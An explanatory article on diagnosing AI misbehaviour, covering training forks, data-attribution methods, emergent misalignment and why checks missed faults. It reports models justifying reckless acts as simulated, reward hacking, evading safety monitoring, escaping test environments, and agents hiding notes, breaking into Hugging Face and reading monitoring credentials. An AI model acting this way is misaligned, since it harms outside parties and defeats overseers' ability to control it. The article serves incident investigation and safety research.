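Anthropic first needed a measurement it could repeat on many models. It built 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, ran each five times, and had a grader score the results from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

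Its older models, going back to Claude 4, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, averaged about 2.4. The average rose to about 4 for Mythos 5, then fell to 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

This is an is/is-not table for models. Something must have changed between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so the differences between them are the place to look for a cause, but there were many, as there are between any two models trained months apart. The score also may not measure the right thing. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on it than Mythos 5, but when Anthropic simulated a capture-the-flag exercise with no legitimate solution, Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 22 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 82 per cent. Something besides biased reasoning, at least as the grader scores it, must account for that gap.

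Comparing checkpoints avoids part of the problem because they come from a single training run. Opus 5 averaged 4.4 early in reinforcement learning, 1.9 in the middle and 1.7 towards the end. A checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning averaged about 5.2, and the released model averaged 4.1. So the later part of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning reduced the tendency, which must have come from either the first half or the data the model learned from before reinforcement learning.

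Checkpoints are most useful when a habit appears suddenly. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding too many disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Because the staff knew when these habits began, they could look for the cause among the tasks the model had been practising at the time. They went back to a checkpoint from before the habits, changed the practice tasks and trained again, losing three days' work. They could not date the start of biased reasoning in the same way, because Anthropic had not been tracking it closely before the incidents and it was already common in models from 2025.

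### Scanning the training episodes

If reinforcement learning had taught Mythos 5 to reason like this, the reasoning should appear in its practice episodes and become more common as training went on. Anthropic had a model read the episodes and flag those in which Claude recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. It flagged 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7 per cent in the middle and 2.0 per cent late.

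Most of the flagged episodes were minor. In 42 per cent, the model reasoned that the tests would not check whatever it was skipping. In another 19 per cent, it made up an excuse for giving up. Only 0.5 per cent involved the claim that nothing was real.

A second scan looked for the combination seen in the Mythos 5 incident, a reckless or dishonest act that the model excused by saying its surroundings were simulated. This combination appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. Most of these episodes involved tasks in which the model had to operate a computer through its screen and a flaw made the intended solution impossible. The model then guessed passwords, invented data or, in one case, paid with a colleague's card because it was "a sandbox anyway". Within these groups of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 per cent early in training to 0.14 per cent late in training.

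The model was right in these episodes, because the websites and the card were fake. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulated environments may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. This is plausible, but counting episodes can't confirm it.

Because the rates did not rise, Anthropic concludes that its training does not obviously reward biased reasoning. The evidence supports this conclusion, but an overall rate can fall while a few faulty tasks keep rewarding the behaviour, if other tasks discourage it more strongly. The rates also do not match how the models behave. Late in training, Opus 5 excused itself in this way more often than Mythos 5, at 0.21 per cent, yet it scored far better on biased reasoning afterwards.

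A scan of written reasoning also misses any reasoning the model does not write down. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Kunvar Thaman that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. If the same rate holds for biased reasoning, a scan would miss more than a quarter of cases.

Checking whether the suspect behaviour earned a higher score would be more direct. OpenAI did this when it traced the goblins in its models' answers to a reward signal designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets its engineers audited, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same task that didn't.

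That reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, so it did not by itself explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. The engineers therefore tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which showed that the habit had spread beyond that personality. OpenAI describes a loop that could have contributed: answers that mentioned goblins earned high scores, then went back into the training data as examples for the model to imitate. The creatures that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's training data fit this explanation.

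This is a much stronger case than anything Anthropic found for Mythos 5, partly because mentions of goblins are easy to count, whereas Anthropic needed a grader to decide what biased reasoning was and whether a given passage contained it. OpenAI showed that the reward favoured the behaviour and that the behaviour grew while the reward was in use. It does not report training the same model with and without the reward, which would have completed the proof.

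### Two runs from one checkpoint

Forking a training run is the closest equivalent in AI to a supplier's test of turning a defect on and off. Engineers continue training from one saved checkpoint twice, with a single difference, so everything the model learned before the fork is the same in both runs.

The difference Anthropic had in mind concerned its "alignment environments", practice tasks meant to teach a model where to stop. It had early versions of a few of these when it trained Mythos 5. In one type, staff take an ordinary task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible to complete, and reward the model only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that these environments made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped.

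So Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with the environments and one without. The second version also used updated rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. As with GPT-4o, the people deciding had to weigh a weak sign of a problem against a clear preference for the model.

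Comparing these two versions can't isolate the effect of removing the environments, because the rewards also changed. A penalty for asking questions might by itself make a model more likely to continue when it is unsure, although Anthropic doesn't report having tested this.

After the incidents, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It compared the resulting model with the released model, which had come from the same checkpoint.

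| | Mean score for biased reasoning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Continued as the released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The released model improved by 1.1 points after the fork, and the other model by 2.4. This is good evidence that such environments can reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that leaving out the early ones caused the problem. The fork used a larger and later collection than the handful removed before release, so it does not show how much that handful would have helped. The shared checkpoint also already scored 5.2, so the environments would have counteracted a tendency that came from somewhere else.

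There is also the question of luck. Two training runs with identical settings give somewhat different models, and Anthropic describes only one run on each side. Running the evaluation many times measures those two models more precisely but does not show how different a third would be. If the mean scores of repeated training runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the averages of *n* runs on each side has a standard deviation of

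*s* √(2/*n*)

Anthropic doesn't report *s*. If it were 1 point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 from chance alone, which is more than the gap of 1.3 in the table. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would fall to about 0.6, and a gap of 1.3 would be hard to attribute to chance. If *s* were only 0.3, one run per condition would already be fairly convincing. Researchers can afford to repeat runs that involve little training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, trained four or five separate models in every condition for this reason. Repeating runs for a model the size of Mythos 5 would be very expensive.

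Anthropic "could not identify a single root cause" of the biased reasoning. It is "reasonably confident" that removing the alignment environments was a mistake, made on imperfect information, and that removing them "likely did contribute to" the model being "unusually misaligned" compared with Anthropic's more recent models. That level of caution seems about right. This account would score poorly on a supplier's scoring sheet that gives no credit for hypotheses, but it is still more than most labs have published about any incident.

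The finding also applies only to Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 had different training, and neither relied on the idea of a simulation. No one has yet explained why they treated strangers' computers as part of an exercise.

### Training a model to cheat

A lab can also start with a suspected cause, train a model with it, and see how the model behaves. Anthropic suspected its own faulty training environments, in which a model can earn a high score by cheating or has no honest way to succeed. When it froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms.

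Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited in training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The model learned to pursue high scores, even in situations far from the tasks it had practised. In simulated tests, it tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. It repeatedly tried to bypass safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It also broke out of a simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies.

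For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this extra training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. In one simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the cheating model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

An even better comparison would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments, because extra training can change a model even if there is nothing to exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* includes this kind of control. Its models train on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which they can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing in the expected answers. The control models train on the same problems with these loopholes closed.

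Still, the difference between 38 per cent and zero is large, and the experiment is good evidence that heavy training on exploitable tasks can make a model reckless in situations that have little to do with those tasks. But this evidence concerns such training in concentrated form, whereas a production run mixes the faulty tasks with many sound ones, some of which train the opposite behaviour.

Anthropic hypothesizes that its incidents were "at least partially related" to the faulty environments it had failed to remove, and it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of test environments more often than others. The Hugging Face simulation fits this poorly in one respect, because Mythos 5, the worst of the released models in most of the other tests, was among the eight that never carried out that attack. Anthropic would have to fork Mythos 5's training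 again and continue it without the faulty environments to find out how much they had contributed.

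## Tracing behaviour to training data

If a fault comes from a model's training examples, the investigator has to find the examples that caused it among thousands or billions of others. Researchers call this data attribution. It can produce a good list of likely causes, but engineers usually have to train a model without those examples to show that they caused the fault.

### What would have happened without these examples

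Data attribution starts from a counterfactual question: how would this output have changed if the developers had left certain examples out? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the question in a precise form. They write the training set as a list of weights *w*, with 1 for every example that is in and 0 for every example that is out. The training procedure *A* turns this list into a model. A measurement *φ* then turns the model into a number, such as the probability it gives to a particular harmful reply. The whole chain is one function,

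*f*(*w*) = *φ*(*A*(*w*))

and the effect of a group of examples is the difference between *f* with the group and *f* without it.

The direct way to find that difference is to retrain the model without the group. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but notes that nobody can afford to do it for every example. If a training run costs $200 and uses 378,000 examples, retraining without each one in turn would cost about $76 million. The results might also be useless, because removing one of ten documents that contain the same falsehood changes almost nothing. Investigators therefore use cheaper estimates to identify likely causes, then retrain to test only a few groups.

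### Influence functions

The usual estimate is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. It works out what would happen if an example counted very slightly less, then extends that result in a straight line to full removal. For a model trained on *n* examples, the estimated change in *φ* from removing the example *z* is

(1/*n*) ∇*φ*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the trained weights and *L*(*z*, *θ*) for the loss, the model's error on *z*. The gradient, ∇, is a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how sharply the average loss curves in every direction, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying *H*⁻¹ by the gradient of the loss on *z* gives the direction in which the weights would move without *z*. The raised T means that this result is multiplied, entry by entry, with the gradient of *φ* and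 the products are added up.

An average is a model small enough to work through by hand. The numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 have an average of 5. This "model" has a single weight *θ*, which minimises the mean of ½(*θ* − *x*)² over the five numbers. For the number 10, the slope of the loss is 5 − 10 = −5. The curvature is 1, and since the measurement is the average itself, its slope is also 1. The formula gives

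(1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−5) = −1

so without the 10 the average should fall to 4. It really falls to 15/4, or 3.75. The estimate divides by five where the exact answer divides by four, an error that would hardly matter with a thousand numbers.

The formula is much harder to apply to language models, because a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Methods differ mainly in how they simplify the Hessian. The crudest leaves it out and compares gradients directly, while a common alternative, K-FAC, approximates it layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train large networks for that long.

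### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

Researchers test such estimates with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random 1 per cent of the examples, retrain, and record how the output changes. They repeat this with many different random removals, then compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the changes correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

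Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does extremely well on this test but needs a lot of compute. It calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, it scored 0.97, while the established methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.995 on a still smaller model, using 300 retrained copies at each of two removal sizes.

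Tracing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed for 500 outputs by measuring mixtures of them. With 100 backward passes instead of 500, the score fell to 0.55, and with 50 it fell to 0.39. This limitation may matter less to an investigator than to a researcher, since an investigation usually concerns one behaviour. The investigator could combine a few hundred bad replies into a single measurement and run only one backward pass.

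Investigators still have good reasons not to rely on MAGIC alone. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, on models far smaller than commercial ones. The researchers also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, which removes the chance variation between training runs. MAGIC's predictions get worse as a larger share of the training data is removed, and an investigator may want to remove a large group.

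The cheaper methods have a poor record on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed badly in most settings. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons by teaching a model made-up facts, such as that an invented function always returns a certain value. Because the facts appeared nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents the model had learned them from. With one document per fact, a popular method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 per cent, and irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

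Part of the problem came from the loss function. If the model already gives a word the probability *p*, the usual gradient for that word includes a factor of (1 − *p*). A word with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even though it may be the word that taught the model the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only on its highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

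The next experiment tested removal and retraining on an existing set of real facts. Removing the documents that the best standard method ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 30 per cent. When the method included both changes, the cut was 46 per cent. The older failures therefore do not show that attribution is hopeless, but an investigator should check which version of a method produced a ranking.

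### Text that resembles an output and text that caused it

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that looks like the output. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model. It did well throughout the tests with made-up facts because the invented names were easy to find.

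A match in the training data shows that the model could have learned something from that document, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. For example, the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training data may have come partly from models that the faulty reward had already affected.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text that resembles a model's output also causes it. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them again after removing every sentence their filter linked to a certain pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Removing the sentences that used such words properly reduced the largest model's accuracy from 86 to 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50,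 so in this case the model had learned the pattern from sentences that resembled its output.

The full model learned about 660 of the facts that its Wikipedia data supported well. The researchers then removed every sentence in which they recognised both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences with only one of the two. The retrained model lost 261 of these facts but still got about 400 right. Some sentences had probably slipped past the filter, and the model may have guessed other answers from related facts. In either case, an investigator who found all the obvious sources of a fact and blamed them for the model's answer would often have been wrong.

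Influence methods did not separate the two well either. At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact contained both names, and for the Wikipedia model 26 per cent did. Many of the others contained only one name, sometimes in fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues regard most of these as indirectly relevant. They may be right, since a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris", but such sentences are little help to someone deciding what to delete.

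### Insecure code and bad advice

Text search cannot find the cause of a fault if the two have no words in common. For example, models trained on insecure code went on to praise Nazis, although the code does not mention Nazis. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original experiment used secure code and insecure code presented as educational as controls, and neither had this effect. The behaviour therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code as well as on the flaws in it.

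A filter for hateful or violent text would not have flagged the security holes in this data. A security specialist reading it would have noticed them, but would have had little reason to expect training on it to cause anything worse than bad code.

The size of the effect is disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argues that the most dramatic results came from selected questions or from prompts that resembled the training code. The commenter points out that a cleaner replication on a Qwen model reached a rate of only 6 per cent. But training on bad advice produces much higher rates, on questions unrelated to code.

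In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice. They asked it 44 general questions ten times each, and another model graded about 45 per cent of the answers as misaligned. They then used different ways of choosing a fifth of the training examples to remove, and retrained the model twelve times for each.

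| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | hardly changed |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | almost 55% |

The influence scores clearly measured something real, since two groups of equal size had opposite effects. But removing the worst fifth lowered the rate by only five points, because the remaining advice was also bad. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. An investigator could have deleted 95 per cent of the bad advice, seen no improvement, and wrongly concluded that the deleted advice was harmless.

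Anyone reading this data would have noticed that the advice was bad, and an automatic harm classifier, WildGuard, flagged all of it. A reader would have found it much harder to tell which examples did the most damage, and these differed between models. WildGuard's confidence was some guide to which ones did, but in most tests the influence scores were a better one.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace a broad trait like this without relying on a particular bad reply. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with being "evil" and estimate how much each training example strengthens it. They tested this on four datasets, including one with insecure code, each half harmless and half harmful. On all four, removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait, and their method did better than ordinary influence functions. A rougher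 version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes.

There is some evidence that such directions are part of the mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) reports that a "toxic persona" feature inside the model controls the behaviour most strongly. It also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This training is a useful remedy, but its success is poor evidence about the cause, because the harmless examples would help whichever data had done the damage. The training may also hide the problem, as further training on good chat did in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

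### Data that gives a reader nothing to notice

Some causes in training data may be impossible to find by reading or searching the text, however carefully. In subliminal learning, a model trained on text written by another model picks up one of that model's traits, even though the text, which may be only lists of numbers, seems unrelated to the trait. The best clue would be a record of which model generated which data, because engineers could then retrain without any data from one source.

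A reader who came across a poisoned document might well notice something odd, such as a strange phrase followed by nonsense, but there may be very few to find. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few poisoned examples were enough to give a model a targeted weakness. If an attacker planted 200 documents among ten million, to take invented numbers, a team that read 10,000 documents at random would have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. If the attacker needs no more documents for a larger training set, the team's chances get worse as the set grows.

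Text search is much better in this case if the harmful output contains something distinctive. If a financial assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product, searching for the product's name could find all the planted examples within minutes. The search would also find honest reviews and news reports about the fraud, so the investigator would still need to test which documents influenced the model.

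### A removal test from start to finish

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model. The model normally refused harmful requests, but after its last stage of training on preferences, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. In that stage, developers used 378,000 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same prompt, and trained the model to prefer the reply marked as accepted.

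Xiao and Aranguri first measured the fault on 120 real prompts, with 100 replies each, before and after this stage. The rate rose sharply, so they could set aside earlier training as the immediate cause. They then recorded the model's internal activity for a refusal and for a harmful reply to the same prompt, took the difference, and averaged it over 150 prompts. For every training pair, they calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected replies. They suspected the pairs whose difference pointed most nearly in the same direction as the averaged difference.

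Many of the top-ranked pairs were plainly mislabelled. The prompt asked for something harmful, often with detailed instructions on format, and the accepted reply complied while the rejected one refused. A person reading these pairs would have noticed the error, but would have had to find them among hundreds of thousands of others, including some in which the accepted reply was the refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference stage from the checkpoint before it, using altered data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful replies by 63 per cent without lowering the model's scores in mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless requests. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut harmful replies by 78 per cent. Twenty models had written the replies in the dataset, and leaving out the four worst cut harmful replies by 84 per cent.

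Removing the pairs gives the best evidence here that they contributed to the fault. Swapping them had a larger effect, but that effect is harder to interpret because swapping removes thousands of bad examples and adds thousands of good ones. The result for the four source models may be the most useful to a lab, because it gives the lab a reason to investigate why anyone accepted those models' replies into the data.

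The ranking cost about $30, compared with about $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having another model grade every pair. For the smallest removals, both alternatives worked better. A team that can afford it should probably compare several lists.

Outsiders could run this test because OLMo's developers publish their data and checkpoints. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that, for most commercial models, only the owner has the weights and training data that attribution requires.

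### Running the test and reading the result

A lab can use the same procedure for its own incidents. It first measures how often the fault occurs, then lists suspect training examples using text search, influence scores, internal directions or the source of the data. Since all these methods miss some relevant examples, the list should include whole groups, such as every example from one supplier, and not only the few hundred highest-ranked examples.

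Next, the lab repeats the last training stage, if that is where the fault appeared. If the suspected data entered in pretraining, a repeat would be far too expensive, and the lab has to train a smaller model. The smaller model must show the fault to begin with. It should also serve to test groups, not to rank single examples, because Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Four versions of the data are worth training on, preferably several times each:

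| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Everything | To confirm that the fault returns |
| Everything except the suspects | To see whether the fault depends on them |
| Everything except a random group of equal size | To see what losing that much data does |
| Clean data plus the suspects | To see whether they are enough to produce the fault |

Suppose the fault occurs in 8 per cent of replies when the model is trained on all the data, 7.8 per cent when a random group is removed and 3 per cent when the suspects are removed. If repeated runs give similar results, the suspects contributed to the fault in this model with this training. They may not be the only cause, since 3 per cent of replies are still faulty without them. The result doesn't show that every suspect contributed, because a few hundred bad examples in a group of 30,000 may account for the whole drop. The lab should also check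 that the model hasn't become worse at the task in which the fault arises, since a model that can no longer write code will write less insecure code.

A failed removal proves much less, because the list may have missed the important examples, or enough similar ones may remain to teach the same thing, as with the bad career advice. If the fourth training run, on clean data plus the suspects, produces the fault but removing the suspects doesn't cure it, there is probably more data like them, and the lab should widen the group of suspects and try again.

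Replacing the examples instead of removing them usually has a larger effect, but it tests something different. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four open models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to pick 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting the chosen examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples strongly changed the behaviour in whichever direction the researchers wanted.

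In a second test, on refusing dangerous requests, deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered one safety score only from 0.84 to 0.83. Rewriting them so that the answers complied with the requests lowered it to 0.42. But rewriting randomly chosen examples also lowered it, to 0.63, though there was no reason to think those examples had taught the model to refuse. Rewriting can help a lab find a remedy, because it shows what a model can learn from new answers to the same prompts, but it cannot show that the old answers caused the fault.

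If the fault persists after the lab has removed every group of training examples it can reasonably suspect, the data becomes a less likely cause, though innocent-looking text could still carry the trait. The investigator should then look again at the rewards and practice tasks, which a search of the examples does not cover.

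## Finding out why the checks missed it

A team that knows why a model misbehaved still has to explain why no check stopped it. This requires different evidence, so the team has to read alert logs and test plans, and ask the people who were on duty what they noticed and how they interpreted it.

### Sorting the failures

The investigator first lists every check the fault got past, from the stage where its cause arose to the alert or complaint that exposed it. The list includes informal checks, such as an engineer mentioning something odd to a colleague. For each check, the investigator asks the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

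| Question | Failure if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a check for this kind of fault? | No check existed | OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery |
| Did it cover the conditions in which the fault occurs? | The check did not cover the case | A motor maker tested its window lifters without a load |
| Did it examine enough cases? | Too few samples | A sample of a million replies will probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million |
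| Did the people who received the signal understand it? | Staff misread the signal | Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms |
| Did they act on it? | Staff understood the signal but did not act | A supervisor used plastic that inspectors had found to be the wrong colour |

Why the checks missed the fault determines what is worth fixing. Testing a larger sample won't help if the test conditions never trigger the fault, and a new monitor adds little if staff already had the information and didn't act on it.

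Poor coverage and too small a sample are easy to confuse, because in both cases the check ran and found nothing. To tell them apart, the investigator gives the check a saved example of the fault. If the check doesn't flag it, coverage was poor, and running the check on more cases like it would not have helped. If the check does flag it, engineers can repeat the original test many more times. If the fault then turns up, the first sample was too small.

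### How many trials a check needs

Since (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance of missing a fault of rate *p* in *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of 1,000 trials has only a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials. The team would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. After release, a product that sends a million replies a day would produce about 100 of these faults daily.

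A clean test result therefore doesn't rule out a fault. If 1,000 trials show no fault, the team can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a million replies a day, that would still allow about 3,000 bad replies daily.

The real chance of detection is often lower than the formula gives. If the grader recognises only half the faults, the 9.5 per cent falls to 4.9 per cent. The trials may also not be independent. A team that runs 20 prompts 50 times each has 1,000 trials, but if the fault depends mainly on the prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 20.

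The formula can also rule out bad luck as an explanation. Suppose a fault appears in one in 100 live replies, but a test of 1,000 replies found none. If the test had matched live conditions, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 23,000. The sample was large enough, so the investigator should look for a difference between the test and real use, or for a grader that can't recognise the fault.

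### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

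The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work offline and without contacting the others. Instead, agents left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI calls this the agents' "message board". The agents also used the service to reach the internet.

The dates in this table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The sorting in the last column is based on the questions above and is not OpenAI's.

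| Date in 2026 | What happened | Why it did not stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 13 May | Agents wrote files, and then notes to one another, in the package service | No check existed, or none covered this |
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet. An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Staff misread the signal or did not act on it |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Staff understood the signal, at least in part, but did not act |
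| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the service offline | Staff misread the signal as an ordinary security flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs | The repairs did not cover other ways out |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Monitors that read models' reasoning existed but did not cover these tests |
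| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. Staff stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in | The check worked, but too late |

The late May entry is hard to classify because OpenAI has not published what the team concluded or whom it told. The team misread the notes if it thought they were a curiosity, but if it reported them and nobody followed up, the failure was in not acting on the report. By then the agents had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, in a separate piece of research that OpenAI has not linked to the July break-in.

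The 27 June alert matters more, because the responders had found the right explanation two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. To check whether that was reasonable, an investigator would collect every similar alert from the previous months. If staff had correctly ignored hundreds of them, the tool probably couldn't distinguish permitted hacking from unauthorised hacking. If such alerts were rare, the problem is more likely the rule for stopping a run, or the lack of one. Telling the staff to be more careful would treat the cause as "human error", an answer Nexteer does not accept from its suppliers.

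On 5 July the responders rightly took the compromised service offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and told the service's developer. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and other responders had traced it eight days earlier. They therefore rebuilt the damaged service without asking why agents were attacking it, and wiped the message board only as a side effect.

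Restarting the tests should have required a separate check, and a quick one might not have been enough. On 6 July, the first three recorded attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so a short trial that day would have looked reassuring. Agents got through just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

During the week of the break-in itself, the main failure was that no monitor was reading the models' reasoning in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says the company already had such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason does not apply to a monitor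 that only raises an alert, which leaves the model's score unchanged.

The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in independently and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's checks never detected it while it was happening. After the alert, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the monitoring tool.

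When agents have had that much access, an investigator also has to check whether they altered the evidence. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read.

None of these failures was clearly due to too few samples. The agents were active enough to crash a service, and people noticed them more than once.

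### The escape point and the systemic cause

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" makes the late May observation a strong candidate for the escape point. By then, more than six weeks before the break-in, staff knew of both the forbidden communication and the forbidden internet access. Monitoring during training could have caught the first notes two weeks before the late May observation, but OpenAI has not made clear whether any monitor was running on those training runs.

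The systemic branch covers why three groups of staff dealt with parts of the same problem in May, June and July without connecting them. OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of model behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. If clear rules were missing, the on-call staff in June had to decide without them whether to interrupt an important test. This is a more useful explanation than carelessness, though OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings.

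### Why the agents did it

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The evidence that alignment failed comes from a search of the models' training and test records.

In training, some agents had earned rewards for cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. In at least one training run that contributed to the research model, this sort of probing became more common as training went on.

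The scorer was also a check, and it failed because it evaluated only the result, not how the agent obtained it. This failure belongs on both branches because it let the cheating pass and trained the model to cheat again.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A team that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a side effect of training models to work together through an approved tool.

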